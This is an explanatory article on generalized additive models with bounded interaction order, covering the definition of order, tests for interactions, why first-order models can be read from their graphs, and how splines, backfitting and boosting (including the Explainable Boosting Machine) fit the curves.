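# Generalized Additive Models of Bounded Interaction Order as Interpretable Models

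## What is a generalized additive model, and what is its interaction order?

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a statistical model that makes a prediction by adding up functions, each of which depends on only one or a few input variables. Statisticians developed GAMs in the 1980s as a more flexible alternative to linear regression. Machine learning researchers have returned to them since about 2012 because a person can plot each function separately and see what the model has learned, which is hardly possible with a large neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees. A GAM's interaction order is the largest number of variables that any one of its functions depends on. A model of order one can be plotted as a set of curves, and a model of order two adds heat maps, but functions of three or more variables are difficult to plot.

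### From straight lines to curves

Linear regression is the natural starting point. Take the task of predicting the strength of concrete from its recipe and its age. Each measured input (the amount of cement, the amount of water, the age in days) is a feature, and with d features x₁, …, x_d the linear model predicts

β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d.

This formula assumes linearity and additivity. Linearity means that an extra kilogram of cement changes the predicted strength by the same amount however much cement the mix already contains. Additivity means that the effect of the extra kilogram does not depend on the water content or the age. A GAM of order one keeps additivity but drops linearity.

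A plain sum can fall below zero or rise above one, so it cannot directly serve as the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome. Logistic regression instead uses the sum to predict the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. A probability of 50% corresponds to log odds of 0, 90% to about 2.2 and 99% to about 4.6. The function g that transforms the prediction into the sum is called the link function. It is the log odds in logistic regression and leaves the prediction unchanged in ordinary linear regression. In 1972 Nelder and Wedderburn grouped both models, along with several others, as generalized linear models.

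Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, kept the link and the sum but replaced each term β_j x_j with an unspecified smooth function of the same feature. For a probability the model becomes

log(p / (1 − p)) = s₀ + s₁(x₁) + … + s_d(x_d).

The data determine the form of each s_j, so the analyst does not have to choose a form such as a square or a logarithm in advance. Machine learning papers now call these one-variable curves "shape functions". Hastie and Tibshirani gave two reasons for adding the curves on the log-odds scale instead of adding probabilities directly. The curves can take any values without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. Also, a known population base rate enters the model only as a constant, which suits medical studies of what raises or lowers an established risk.

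A more general method would estimate one smooth function of all the features together by averaging the outcomes of similar cases. With many features, hardly any cases are similar, so the average has to include dissimilar ones and becomes a poor estimate. This is the curse of dimensionality, which Hastie and Tibshirani call the chief motive for the additive form. Estimating a curve in one feature requires only cases that are close in that feature, and there are usually enough of them. But if the true relationship is not additive, an additive model is biased, and no amount of data will remove that bias. Hastie and Tibshirani could only hope that it would be much smaller than the bias of smoothing in many dimensions.

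One of their examples concerned 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer at a University of Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. The outcome was survival for at least five years, and the features were the patient's age, the year of the operation and the number of lymph nodes that tested positive. They measured misfit by the deviance, which is lower for a better fit. A constant alone gave 353.67, and straight lines in the three features reduced it to 328.75. Replacing the lines with curves reduced it to about 308, but added flexibility equivalent to four or five parameters. An earlier analysis of the same patients had reached 302.30 with a hand-built, seven-parameter formula that included the product of age and year of operation. The rest of the formula closely resembled the fitted curves, so the product may well account for the remaining gap. If so, restricting the model to additive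 terms made the fit slightly worse even in the paper that introduced these models.

*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) fitted a model of this kind to 1,030 concrete samples with eight features. The outcome depended almost linearly on cement but followed complicated curves in water and age, and the paper points out that the slopes of a purely linear model would have been misleading to interpret. The paper also used 10,000 artificial data points generated from the formula x₁ + x₂² + √x₃ + log(x₄) + exp(x₅) + 2 sin(x₆) plus random noise. Since no two features interact in this formula, six curves can reproduce the data perfectly apart from the noise, and each graph shows one term of the formula.

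### Early history

Statisticians were interested in additivity long before anyone fitted such curves. *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Enouen and Liu, 2026) traces the study of interactions to Ronald Fisher's analysis of variance, published in 1925 and based on decades of crop data from an English research station. In 1949, John Tukey identified non-additivity as the key property of an interaction. Because experiments were expensive, researchers often reduced the number of trials by ignoring interactions among three or more variables or assuming they were zero. Researchers were therefore limiting interaction order long before anyone argued that doing so makes models interpretable.

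Friedman and Stuetzle proposed regression with a sum of smooth functions in 1981, and Stone added theory in 1985. Hastie and Tibshirani combined the sum with the link function in a 1984 technical report, then in the 1986 paper and a 1990 book. They treated interactions briefly, by defining a new feature as the product of two or more existing ones and fitting a curve to it. This captures effects that depend on the product but misses other joint effects. Meanwhile, Grace Wahba and her students were fitting general functions of two variables, and by the early 1990s this line of work had a notation covering a constant term and functions of one, two, three, or more variables.

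Around 2000, researchers found that boosting, a method that adds up many weak predictors, worked surprisingly well with "stumps", decision trees that make only one split. A stump uses a single feature, so a sum of stumps is an additive model of order one. As Enouen and Liu remark, many researchers had been training additive models without realizing it. In the 1980s GAMs were a flexible alternative to linear regression, but people now choose them mainly because they are simpler than boosted forests and neural networks.

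### The definition of order n

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, state the general definition. A function f of d variables is a generalized additive model of order n if it is possible to write

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S),

where S runs over all sets of at most n variables and x_S stands for the values of the variables in S. Each f_S is a component function. The empty set contributes a constant. With three variables, order one allows the constant and f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂) and f₃(x₃). Order two adds f₁₂(x₁, x₂), f₁₃(x₁, x₃) and f₂₃(x₂, x₃), and order three adds f₁₂₃(x₁, x₂, x₃). Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, use the labels GAM-1, GAM-2 and GAM-k for the same ladder. When there is a link function, as in the formulation of Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation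 Models*, the sum gives g of the expected outcome, and f stands for that sum.

The definition does not require the component functions to be smooth or nonzero. A model of order one is therefore also a model of order two whose pairwise terms are all zero, so the classes are nested. At n = d, the sum may include a function of all the variables at once. That function can be f itself, with every other component set to zero, so every function qualifies, including a random forest, a neural network, or a lookup table. The definition therefore restricts f only when n is less than d. The interaction order of f is the smallest n for which such a sum exists. It depends on the function, not on how it is written, and it does not determine the components, because many different sums can give the same f once interactions are allowed.

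Researchers do not always use the term GAM as defined above. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), Lou, Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that sums of low-order components are called GAMs, but they use the term only for sums of one-variable functions. They introduced the name GA2M for models that also include functions of selected pairs of variables.

### A test for interaction

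Because order belongs to the function, there should be a way to find it from the function's values alone. Take two variables with values a and b and hold all the others fixed. Changing the first variable from a to a' changes the output by f(a', b) − f(a, b). If the second variable has the value b' instead, the same change produces f(a', b') − f(a, b'). The two variables do not interact if these effects are always equal, that is, if the mixed difference

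f(a', b') − f(a', b) − f(a, b') + f(a, b)

is zero for every choice of the four values and for every setting of the remaining variables.

*Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008) gives an equivalent definition, in which two variables do not interact if f is the sum of one function that does not depend on the first variable and another that does not depend on the second. Any such sum has zero mixed difference, because a function that does not depend on the second variable has the same value at b and b', so its four contributions cancel in pairs, and the same holds for a function that does not depend on the first. Conversely, if the mixed difference is always zero, then for any reference values a₀ and b₀, f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀), which is a sum of the required kind.

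Interaction in this sense is unrelated to correlation, which Sorokina and colleagues stress because some authors use the word for both. Height and weight are correlated, but a model that adds a height curve to a weight curve has no interaction between them. A function that equals 1 when two independent coin tosses match and 0 otherwise does have an interaction, because the effect of each toss depends entirely on the other.

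Lou and colleagues' 2013 paper gives the example log(x₁² x₃) + x₂x₃, with positive x₁ and x₃. Although x₁ and x₃ share a logarithm, they don't interact, because log(x₁² x₃) equals 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃) and their mixed difference is therefore zero. It is also zero for x₁ and x₂, which share no term. For x₂ and x₃, the logarithms cancel and the product remains. Moving x₂ from 1 to 2 and x₃ from 1 to 3 gives 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. The function has one interacting pair and order two, with components 2 log(x₁), log(x₃) and x₂x₃.

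To test for a bound of n, apply the same idea to sets of n + 1 variables. Give each of these variables an old value and a new one, evaluate f at all 2ⁿ⁺¹ combinations, and add the results with alternating signs: plus where an even number of variables keep their old value, minus where the number is odd. For three variables this is

f(a', b', c') − f(a', b', c) − f(a', b, c') − f(a, b', c') + f(a', b, c) + f(a, b', c) + f(a, b, c') − f(a, b, c).

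A function has order at most n exactly when this alternating sum is zero for every set of n + 1 variables, every choice of their values and every setting of the remaining variables. The "only if" direction holds because each component function has at most n variables, so at least one of the n + 1 does not affect it, and its contributions cancel in pairs, as before.

The other half requires building the components. We fix a reference point, called the anchor, and use its coordinates for all the old values and for the variables outside a set S. The alternating sum for S then depends only on the variables in S, so it can serve as the component f_S. *Infinite-dimensional integration and the multivariate decomposition method* (2015) gives this formula for an anchor at zero and notes that evaluating a component of k variables takes at most 2ᵏ evaluations of f. The components for all sets add up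 to f. If the alternating sums vanish for every set of n + 1 variables, they also vanish for larger sets, so f is a sum of functions of at most n variables. According to *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (2024), if some decomposition of f has no component for a given set of variables or for any larger set containing it, neither does the anchored decomposition. For sufficiently smooth functions, *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* (2024) expresses each anchored component as an integral of a mixed partial derivative, so order at most n means that every mixed derivative in n + 1 different variables is zero.

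Ruling out an interaction between two variables requires checking every setting of the others, because a test at a single setting can miss it. In x₁x₂x₃, for example, x₁ and x₂ don't interact when x₃ is 0 but do when x₃ is 1.

All three pairs of variables can also interact without a three-way interaction. Sorokina and colleagues contrast x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ with x₁ raised to the power x₂ + x₃. For the first function, moving all three variables from 0 to 1 gives an alternating sum of 3 − 3 = 0, and its order is two. For the second, moving x₁ from 1 to 2 and the others from 0 to 1 gives a sum of 1, and its order is three. A three-way interaction requires all three pairs to interact, so a search needs to examine only those triples whose pairs have all shown an interaction.

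Models fitted to noisy data rarely produce an interaction of exactly zero, so we need to measure its strength. In *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) average the model's output over all variables except two, then compute the share of variation in the resulting two-variable function that remains after subtracting the one-variable averages. The share is zero if the pair does not interact, and a version with the alternating signs above measures three-way interactions. They tested the measure on 5,000 artificial cases with 100 variables, only eight of which affected the outcome. After allowing for the values that noise alone would produce, they recovered the one triple and the one separate pair they had built in. They warn, however, that when variables are highly correlated, even an accurate model can contain interactions that are absent from the process it models.

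### Order depends on the scale

Whether variables interact depends on the scale used to measure the output. The three-variable term in Friedman and Popescu's artificial data was a product of three exponential functions, and the logarithm of such a product is a sum. A simpler example is exp(x₁ + x₂). Moving both variables from 0 to 1 gives a mixed difference of e² − 2e + 1, or about 2.95, so the function has order two on its original scale. Under a log link, the sum only has to reproduce the logarithm of the output, which is x₁ + x₂, so the order is one.

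The same thing happens in every logistic model, where it is easier to overlook. Suppose a first-order model starts from log odds of −4 and each of two risk factors adds 2. The predicted probability is 1.8% with neither factor, 11.9% with either one and 50% with both. The factors do not interact on the log-odds scale, but the first factor raises the probability by about 10 percentage points when the second is absent and 38 when it is present, which most people would call an interaction. Sorokina and colleagues ruled out generalized linear models for their detection method because the transformation disguises additive structure. Saying that a model has no interactions is therefore incomplete without specifying the link function.

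Some interactions remain whatever link is chosen. Suppose the output is 1 when two switches are in different positions and 0 when they are in the same position. After any one-to-one transformation g, the mixed difference is 2(g(0) − g(1)), which is never zero. Each switch reverses the effect of the other, and a change of scale cannot undo that. If one variable only strengthens the effect of the other, as in the exponential example, a change of scale can sometimes remove the interaction. The analyst usually fixes the scale beforehand, but some methods estimate it from the data. A method that Breiman and Friedman published in 1985 estimates a transformation of the outcome along with the curves, and Hastie and Tibshirani describe their own extension, which estimates the link.

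### How many terms a bound allows

A bound on the order limits how many variables each component can use, but the number of possible components still grows quickly. With 20 features there are 20 single-variable functions, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Without a bound there are 2²⁰ sets of variables, a little over a million. With d features there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 features give 499,500 pairs. Millions of features would give trillions of pairs, which Lou and colleagues in 2013 considered almost impossible to test.

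People won't read 190 heat maps, let alone half a million, so a GA2M keeps only a small number of pairs. Much of the research on these models is about how to choose those pairs. Jia and colleagues, who also allow triples, compare selection methods on models with one to eight interaction terms, and remark that each additional term tends to make a model harder to interpret. Interaction order doesn't measure the number of terms. A first-order model with 2,000 curves has the lowest order possible for a model with any inputs, but it would still take hours to read.

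### The name "glassbox-GAM"

Researchers often call low-order models "glassbox" models. In their survey, Enouen and Liu use the term for any model that is interpretable in itself, unlike a black box, which someone has to explain after the fact. They distinguish it from "white box", which describes how much access a person has to a model's internal workings, even if those are hard to understand.

Bordt and von Luxburg use "Glassbox-GAM" in two ways in the same paper. Where they define order n, they apply the term to models with n = 1, 2 or 3, because the one-variable functions are easy to visualize. Later, they define a Glassbox-GAM as a model without any interaction, and the Glassbox-GAM in their accuracy comparison has order one, so that comparison covers only models made up of one-variable curves. The wider usage is generous for n = 3, since a function of three variables does not fit on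 one flat heat map and a reader has to go through it slice by slice.

Other recent papers tie the word to different properties. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) applies it to predictors whose additive structure is imposed from the start, including models with components up to any preset order. *ParamBoost* (2026) applies it to models whose whole predictive function can be inspected across all possible inputs. A model can have both properties and still be hard to understand. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that common methods learn two-variable functions that are too jagged and uneven for practitioners to interpret or compare with expert knowledge. Koike keeps the order at two but requires each pairwise function to be a single smooth hill, an asymmetric version of the two-dimensional bell curve. On six tabular benchmarks, these models were about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly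 as accurate as GA2Ms.

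## Why can a model without interactions be read from its graphs?

A reader can understand a first-order model from its graphs because each feature has the same effect on the model's score in every case. The score is the sum before the link function turns it into a prediction, so in a logistic model it is the log odds.

Suppose one feature, x_i, with the shape function f_i, changes from a to b while all the others keep their values. The constant and the terms for the other d − 1 features are the same before and after, so they cancel, and the score changes by

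f_i(b) − f_i(a).

No other feature appears in this difference, so anyone who has the curve for x_i can measure the effect as a difference between two heights without knowing anything else about the case. Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989), in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, considered this a stronger reason to use additive models than their statistical advantages in many dimensions. Linear regression has the same property.

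A slope gives the effect of one extra unit from any starting point, but on a curve that effect depends on where you start. Ten more years of age may matter little at 30 and a great deal at 75. Shalizi (2015), in *Additive Models*, counts this as an advantage because real effects also depend on the starting point.

Each term has its own graph, so d curves and a constant show the whole model. Ten features with 20 possible values each give 20¹⁰ possible inputs, about ten trillion, but 200 heights and a constant are enough to compute the score for all of them. Only first-order models can be described completely by one curve per feature, because if no feature's effect ever depends on another feature, then by the mixed-difference test no pair interacts and the model has order one.

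To compute a single prediction, the reader finds the person's value on each graph's horizontal axis, reads off the height of the curve, adds up the heights and the constant, and converts the total with the link function. Software can also do this, as with the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used GAM that builds its component functions from many small decision trees. According to InterpretML's documentation page *Explainable Boosting Machine*, each function acts as a lookup table, and users can sort the contributions to see which features most affected a prediction.

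A curve is readable however complicated the function that produces it. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Frosst and colleagues (2020) trained a separate neural network for each feature and added up the outputs. Nobody could make sense of the weights in the network for age, but that network has one input and one output, so a graph can show every value it produces. They stress that the graphs describe exactly how the model computes a prediction, which an explanation added afterwards may not do.

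### A worked example

An invented model predicts the risk that a hospital patient dies. Its constant is −2.2 in log odds, or a probability of about 10%. The age curve is −0.3 at age 45 and +0.4 at age 85. The other terms add up to zero for patient A and 2.0 for patient B, with 1.2 from low blood pressure and 0.8 from a fast heart rate. At 85, patient B has a score of −2.2 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 0.2, which is a probability of 55.0%.

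| | Log odds at 45 | Log odds at 85 | Odds at 45 | Odds at 85 | Probability at 45 | Probability at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | −2.5 | −1.8 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 7.6% | 14.2% |
| Patient B | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 37.8% | 55.0% |

The higher age adds 0.7 to the log odds of both patients, which roughly doubles their odds (e^0.7 ≈ 2.01). The probability, however, rises by 6.6 percentage points for patient A and 17.2 for patient B. Because the effect of age is fixed for log odds but not for probability, a reader also needs the total of the other terms to work out how a change in age affects a patient's probability.

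The meaning of the heights changes with the link. In a model of concrete strength with no transformation, the heights are in units of strength. Shalizi models the logarithm of house prices in California, so moving to a point 0.1 higher on a graph raises the predicted price by about 10.5%, whatever the values of the other features.

The calculation compares two patients who differ in age but have the same values for every other feature in the model. It doesn't show what would happen if someone changed a feature. A curve can describe a model exactly and still be dangerous as medical advice. For example, one pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

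A shape function also differs from a plot of the outcome against one feature. Buja and colleagues modelled ozone concentration with three weather measurements, including the height and temperature of the base of an inversion layer. The additive model's curve for height was quite different from the curve from smoothing ozone against height alone. Height and temperature are negatively correlated, and Buja and colleagues suggest that height was acting as a proxy for temperature when temperature was missing from the model.

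### Why partial dependence plots are different

Analysts also draw one curve per feature for full-complexity models, and these curves can look just like shape functions. They usually use the partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To find its height at age 45, the analyst sets the age of every case in the data to 45, leaves the other features unchanged, runs the model on the altered cases and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives the curve.

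In a first-order model, when age is set to 45 in every case, each score is f_i(45) plus terms that do not involve age. The average score is therefore f_i(45) plus a constant, so the plot of average scores has exactly the same shape as the age curve. In a model with interactions, the average may not describe any individual case.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues demonstrated this in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) with 1,000 artificial cases and three features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The outcome was 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ plus random noise, with an extra 10x₂ whenever x₃ was at least zero. The slope in x₂ was therefore −5 for about half of the cases and +5 for the rest. They fitted a boosted ensemble of trees, and its partial dependence plot for x₂ was nearly flat. A reader would conclude that x₂ hardly matters, although moving it from −1 to 1 changes the expected outcome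 by ten units in every case.

Their remedy is the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which draws a separate curve for each case. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In the artificial example, the ICE plot showed some curves going up and others going down. If a feature has no interactions, the curves all have the same shape and differ only in level. Parallel curves and crossing curves can have the same average, so a partial dependence plot alone cannot establish that a model is additive.

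The same problem appeared in real data. A random forest predicted house prices in Boston census tracts, and its average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline. But the individual curves diverged by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Older homes tended to go with higher predicted prices in tracts where houses had more rooms than the median, and with lower ones elsewhere.

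ICE plots show this variation, but *FINCH* (2025) notes that they are more cluttered. They also don't identify its cause, unless the analyst colours the lines by a second feature and happens to choose the right one. Koike makes a similar criticism of plots based on Shapley values, which credit each feature with a share of a single prediction. In a boosted-tree model of Titanic survival, passengers with the same value of a feature received very different credits for it, and the plot did not show which other features were responsible.

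When features are correlated, setting everyone's age to 85 also creates combinations that hardly exist, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against partial dependence plots when features are highly correlated. In a first-order model, such combinations cannot distort the shape of the plot, because the age term is the same in all of them. The correlation can still make the right age curve hard to learn.

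Partial dependence and shape functions are equivalent only for the score. Suppose half of all patients are like patient A in the worked example and half are like patient B. Averaging their probabilities gives a rise from 22.7% to 34.6% between ages 45 and 85, about 12 percentage points, but neither group has that increase.

### How to draw the curves

The height of a single curve depends on the choice of zero point. Adding 5 to every value of the age curve and subtracting 5 from the constant leaves every prediction unchanged. Modellers usually shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and add the amount removed to the constant. A positive height then means that the feature's value adds more to the score than the feature does on average. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a user can also delete a centred term without changing the average score.

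Centring makes the heights relative to a particular group of people. If a hospital with older patients centres the same age curve on its own data, the height at age 70 may move from above zero to below it. Differences between heights on the same curve don't change, so they are safer to compare than the heights. In a centred logistic model, the constant is the average of the patients' log odds, which generally differs from the log odds of their average risk. For example, two patients with log odds of −4 and 0 have an average score of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 11.9%, but their average probability is 25.9%.

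All the graphs also need the same vertical scale. Plotting programs often stretch each curve to fill its panel, which makes a weak effect look as large as a strong one. When Buja and colleagues put their three ozone curves on a common scale, the temperature of the inversion base clearly had the strongest effect.

A curve looks just as definite where it is based on three cases as where it is based on thousands. In their 1986 graphs, Hastie and Tibshirani drew circles with areas proportional to the number of patients. Agarwal and colleagues shade the background darker where there are more data, and overlay thin curves from many separately trained models to show where they differ. In a 2012 spam-detection example from Lou and colleagues, smooth curves for several word frequencies rose or fell steeply at the right-hand edge, where there were few data. Those slopes would have been the most striking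 part of the graphs if the graphs had not also shown very wide confidence intervals there.

When a model has more than a few terms, a reader also needs to know which to look at first. Lou and colleagues (2013) rank terms by their standard deviation over the data. For a linear term with a standardized feature, this is the absolute value of the coefficient. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes two other measures in use, the variance and the average absolute distance from the mean. The variance gives the same ranking as the standard deviation, but the average distance may not.

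For example, suppose a rare condition affects 1% of patients and adds 3.0 to their log odds of death, while a common one affects half of patients and adds 0.6. Both terms have a standard deviation of about 0.30. The average distance from the mean is 0.30 for the common condition and 0.06 for the rare one, so ranking by average distance would put the rare condition far down the list. Yet it multiplies the odds of death by about 20 for the patients who have it. A ranking over the whole population is a poor guide to what matters for one person, so the contributions to an individual prediction need their own ranking.

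### What pairs and triples change

Adding a pairwise term breaks the constant-effect argument for the two features involved. If x_i has pairwise terms with several partners x_j, changing it from a to b changes the score by

f_i(b) − f_i(a) + Σ_j [f_ij(b, x_j) − f_ij(a, x_j)].

With interactions, the effect of changing a feature also depends on the values of the features it interacts with. Suppose the risk model gains a term for age and low blood pressure. For patients with low blood pressure, the term is −0.2 at age 45 and +0.5 at 85. For the others, it is 0 and −0.1. The age curve still rises by 0.7 between those ages, but the total increase in log-odds is 1.4 with low blood pressure and 0.6 without it, which multiplies the odds by about 4.1 and 1.8. Neither the age curve nor the heat map shows these totals alone, so the reader has to add the two.

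*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) shows how interactions make a GA2M of hourly bicycle rentals hard to read from its graphs. The hour of the day appeared in one curve and seven heat maps. Changing the hour from 8 to 10 a.m. lowered the prediction by 257 to 430 rentals for the middle 90% of working-day cases, but raised it by 54 to 215 on days off. The hour's contribution to a single prediction had no unique value, because each heat map shows a joint effect of two features. To check whether the prediction always falls through the evening, a reader would have to compare every row of every heat map with the curve, which the paper considers infeasible for a person.

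With a first-order model, a reader can answer all of these questions from one curve, but here the answers would be misleading. Rentals peak at commuting times on working days and around midday on days off, and a single curve has to average the two patterns.

The same paper proposes drawing the interaction as separate curves, one for working days and one for days off. These are much easier to read than a heat map. At 8 a.m., for example, their heights are +246 and −122. But the hour also determines which of two temperature curves applies, and the switch falls between 6 and 7 a.m. Moving the hour across that point adds between 36 and 334 rentals that the hour's own curves leave out, so the graph needs a dotted line as a warning.

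Some pairwise terms are easy to read. Shalizi's house price model first had separate curves for latitude and longitude, which makes little sense because the two surely interact. Replacing them with one joint function reduced the typical error on the logarithmic scale from 0.27 to 0.25 on the data used for fitting. The joint function can be drawn as a map of California, on which prices rise towards the coast, and especially towards the large coastal cities. The map is easy to read because it shows the full effect of latitude and longitude in the model, and because readers already know the geography.

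People have to read a three-variable term slice by slice, as a series of heat maps. If each variable has 20 possible values, a curve has 20 heights, a heat map has 400 cells, and a three-variable term has 8,000 cells spread over 20 heat maps. Finding the effect of one feature in the triple can also require reading that feature's curve and the two heat maps that pair it with the other two.

### Few variables per graph, but how many graphs?

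Even a first-order model can have too many graphs to survey. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a model with a small number of inputs fits on a single page. Their model of deaths in intensive care had 17 features, and they printed 16 curves, omitting one that was flat. In 2013 Lou and colleagues fitted a GA2M to web search data with more than 130 features and 1,000 pairs. They printed the ten strongest curves and the ten strongest heat maps. BM25, a standard relevance score that search engineers usually consider one of the more powerful features, ranked 70th among the single features and so did not appear. Another of their datasets had about 5,000 features, which would mean thousands of curves even without any pairs.

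Showing only the strongest terms gives up some of the exactness that made the graphs attractive. If a hundred weak terms vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of 1.0, which is larger than the whole difference between ages 45 and 85 in the invented risk model. In 2012 Lou and colleagues suggested removing the weak terms and fitting the remaining curves again, which makes the display complete but may reduce accuracy. They also remarked that even linear models become less intelligible when they have hundreds of terms. Pairs make this worse. Koike found it difficult to grasp the overall picture of an EBM for the Titanic data even after limiting the number of pairs to half the number of features, a tenth of the software's default.

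That 2012 paper also defines interpretability to mean that "users can understand the contribution of individual features in the model". This definition fits first-order models very well, since it permits a curve of any shape and rules out complex interactions. The paper gives linear models three plus signs for intelligibility, additive models two and full-complexity models one. Its experiments measured prediction error, so these grades are based on the argument about structure, not on tests with users.

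GA2Ms fit the definition less well, since a heat map shows the contribution of two features together. In 2012 Lou and colleagues thought pairwise terms might preserve "some of the intelligibility" of their models. A year later they called models with such terms "still intelligible" because people can look at a heat map. Being able to plot a term is a weaker requirement than understanding what each feature contributes.

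The definition does not limit the number of terms or how jagged a curve may be. It also assumes that the reader understands the features. Agarwal and colleagues mention in a footnote that GAMs are interpretable only if their features are, and a curve for an unexplained code or an obscure composite score explains very little. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether users understand the contributions. Zhang and colleagues also urge restraint in calling additive models interpretable, because when features are strongly related, models with different curves can predict almost equally well. A user may then understand one model's curves and still draw conclusions about the data that a similarly accurate model would contradict.

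## How are the curves learned and the interacting pairs chosen?

To fit a first-order model, an algorithm has to find d curves whose sum predicts the outcome well without following the noise in the data. When features are correlated, the best shape for one curve depends on the others, so the algorithm cannot fit each curve separately. Statisticians traditionally used smooth curves, while much current software builds the curves from small decision trees or neural networks. To add pairwise terms, the software also needs a quick way to find the pairs that matter, because fitting a heat map for every possible pair would take too long.

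### Splines with a roughness penalty

A spline is a smooth curve that joins polynomial pieces end to end. It has the form

f(x) = β₁b₁(x) + … + β_K b_K(x),

where the analyst fixes the basis functions b₁, …, b_K beforehand and estimates only the coefficients from the data. An additive model built from splines is therefore a linear regression with K columns for each feature. With ten features and ten basis functions each, it has 100 coefficients and a constant.

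Ordinary least squares would use this freedom to follow noise. The usual remedy, which Lou and colleagues included in their 2012 comparison, is to minimize

Σ (y − prediction)² + λ Σ_j ∫ f_j''(x)² dx.

The second derivative f'' measures how sharply a curve bends. Between 0 and 1, a straight line has a penalty of 0 and the curve x² has a penalty of 4. A ripple that rises and falls ten times and is 0.1 high has a penalty of about 78,000, so it remains in the fitted curve only if the data support it strongly or λ is tiny. A very large λ forces every curve to be a straight line, which gives linear regression again. For any given λ, solving a single system of linear equations gives the coefficients of all the curves. The software package mgcv, which Lou and colleagues used, also chooses λ automatically by estimating the error on cases left out of the fit.

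For a yes-or-no outcome, the algorithm solves a series of such problems. For each case, it computes a target equal to the current log odds plus (y − p)/(p(1 − p)), where y is the outcome, coded 1 or 0, and p is the current predicted probability that y is 1. It fits the curves to these targets, giving each case the weight p(1 − p), and repeats both steps until the curves almost stop changing.

Because splines are smooth, they can miss real jumps, such as a change in risk at a threshold where doctors begin a treatment. They also require much more computation for interactions. If one variable needs ten basis functions, a pair needs 100 and a triple 1,000.

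### Backfitting

Backfitting works with any method that can fit a single curve. All the curves start at zero. The algorithm fits the first curve to the outcome, the second to the residuals (the part of the outcome that the first leaves unexplained), and so on to the last feature. Then it returns to the first feature, discards the old curve and fits a new one to what the other d − 1 curves leave unexplained. It repeats this for each feature in turn until the curves stop changing.

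An invented example shows why one pass is not enough. Ten cases have two yes-or-no features, A and B. Four cases have both, four have neither, one has only A and one has only B. The outcome is 10 with A and 0 without it, so B has no effect. Suppose the algorithm starts with B. The average outcome is 8 with B and 2 without, so it estimates an effect of 6 for B. Fitting A to the residuals then gives an effect of 6.4. In the second round the estimates are 2.16 for B and 8.70 for A, and in the third they are 0.78 and 9.53. They converge to the correct values, 0 and 10, because each new fit for B uses a better estimate for A.

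### Boosting one feature at a time

Boosting also fits residuals, but it keeps every earlier fit. In the version that Lou and colleagues used in 2012, each round goes through the features in order. For each feature, the algorithm computes the residuals of the whole current model, fits a small tree to them that can split only on that feature, and adds the tree's output to the feature's curve. A tree with two leaves is a single step, for example −0.3 up to age 70 and +0.5 above it. After 1,000 rounds, each curve is the sum of 1,000 small trees, which can approximate both smooth curves and sudden jumps.

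For a yes-or-no outcome, the residual is y − p, and a leaf's value, in log odds, is the sum of its residuals divided by the sum of p(1 − p). If a leaf holds ten patients, each with a predicted risk of 10%, and two of them die, the leaf's value is (2 − 1)/0.9, or about 1.1.

Most software multiplies each tree by a learning rate well below 1 before adding it, which makes the order of the features matter much less. In the ten-case example with full steps, one round gives effects of 6 for B and 6.4 for A if B comes first, but 0 for B and 10 for A if A comes first. With a learning rate of 0.1, the effects are 0.60 for B and 0.96 for A if B comes first, and 0.54 and 1.00 if A does. B's estimated effect still grows to about 2.5 after 11 rounds before shrinking towards zero, so a model that stopped training then would show an effect that doesn't exist.

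To choose the number of rounds, Lou and colleagues held out each fifth of the training data in turn and counted the rounds until the error on it stopped improving. They then trained on all the data for the average number of rounds. They also replaced each tree with the average of 100 trees fitted to random resamples of the data (bagging). Boosting with bagged trees of two to four leaves was more accurate than splines or backfitting on most of their datasets. Backfitting needs larger trees because it rebuilds the entire curve each time.

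### How the Explainable Boosting Machine works

An EBM combines boosting with binning and bagging. It first groups each continuous feature's values into bins, so a tree only considers cuts at the boundaries between bins. According to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, the default maximum is 1,024 bins for a curve and 64 per feature for a pairwise term. A tree for a single feature has two leaves, with at least four cases in each. The default learning rate is 0.015 for classification and 0.04 for regression, and training stops after 100 rounds without improvement on held-out cases.

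InterpretML still describes the EBM as a cyclic method that trains on each feature in turn, but that description has been incomplete since February 2024, when version 0.5.1 turned on greedy steps by default, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*. A greedy step updates the term that is expected to improve the model most, rather than the next one in the cycle. The default ratio is ten greedy steps to one cyclic step, and the default settings now use the cyclic passes to update the estimates of how much each feature could contribute. Version 0.5.1 also turned on smoothing, a series of heavily restrained early rounds that set the basic shape of each curve. According to the documentation, these changes can alter the graphs, so an EBM from a paper published before 2024 may look different from one fitted to the same data with the current software.

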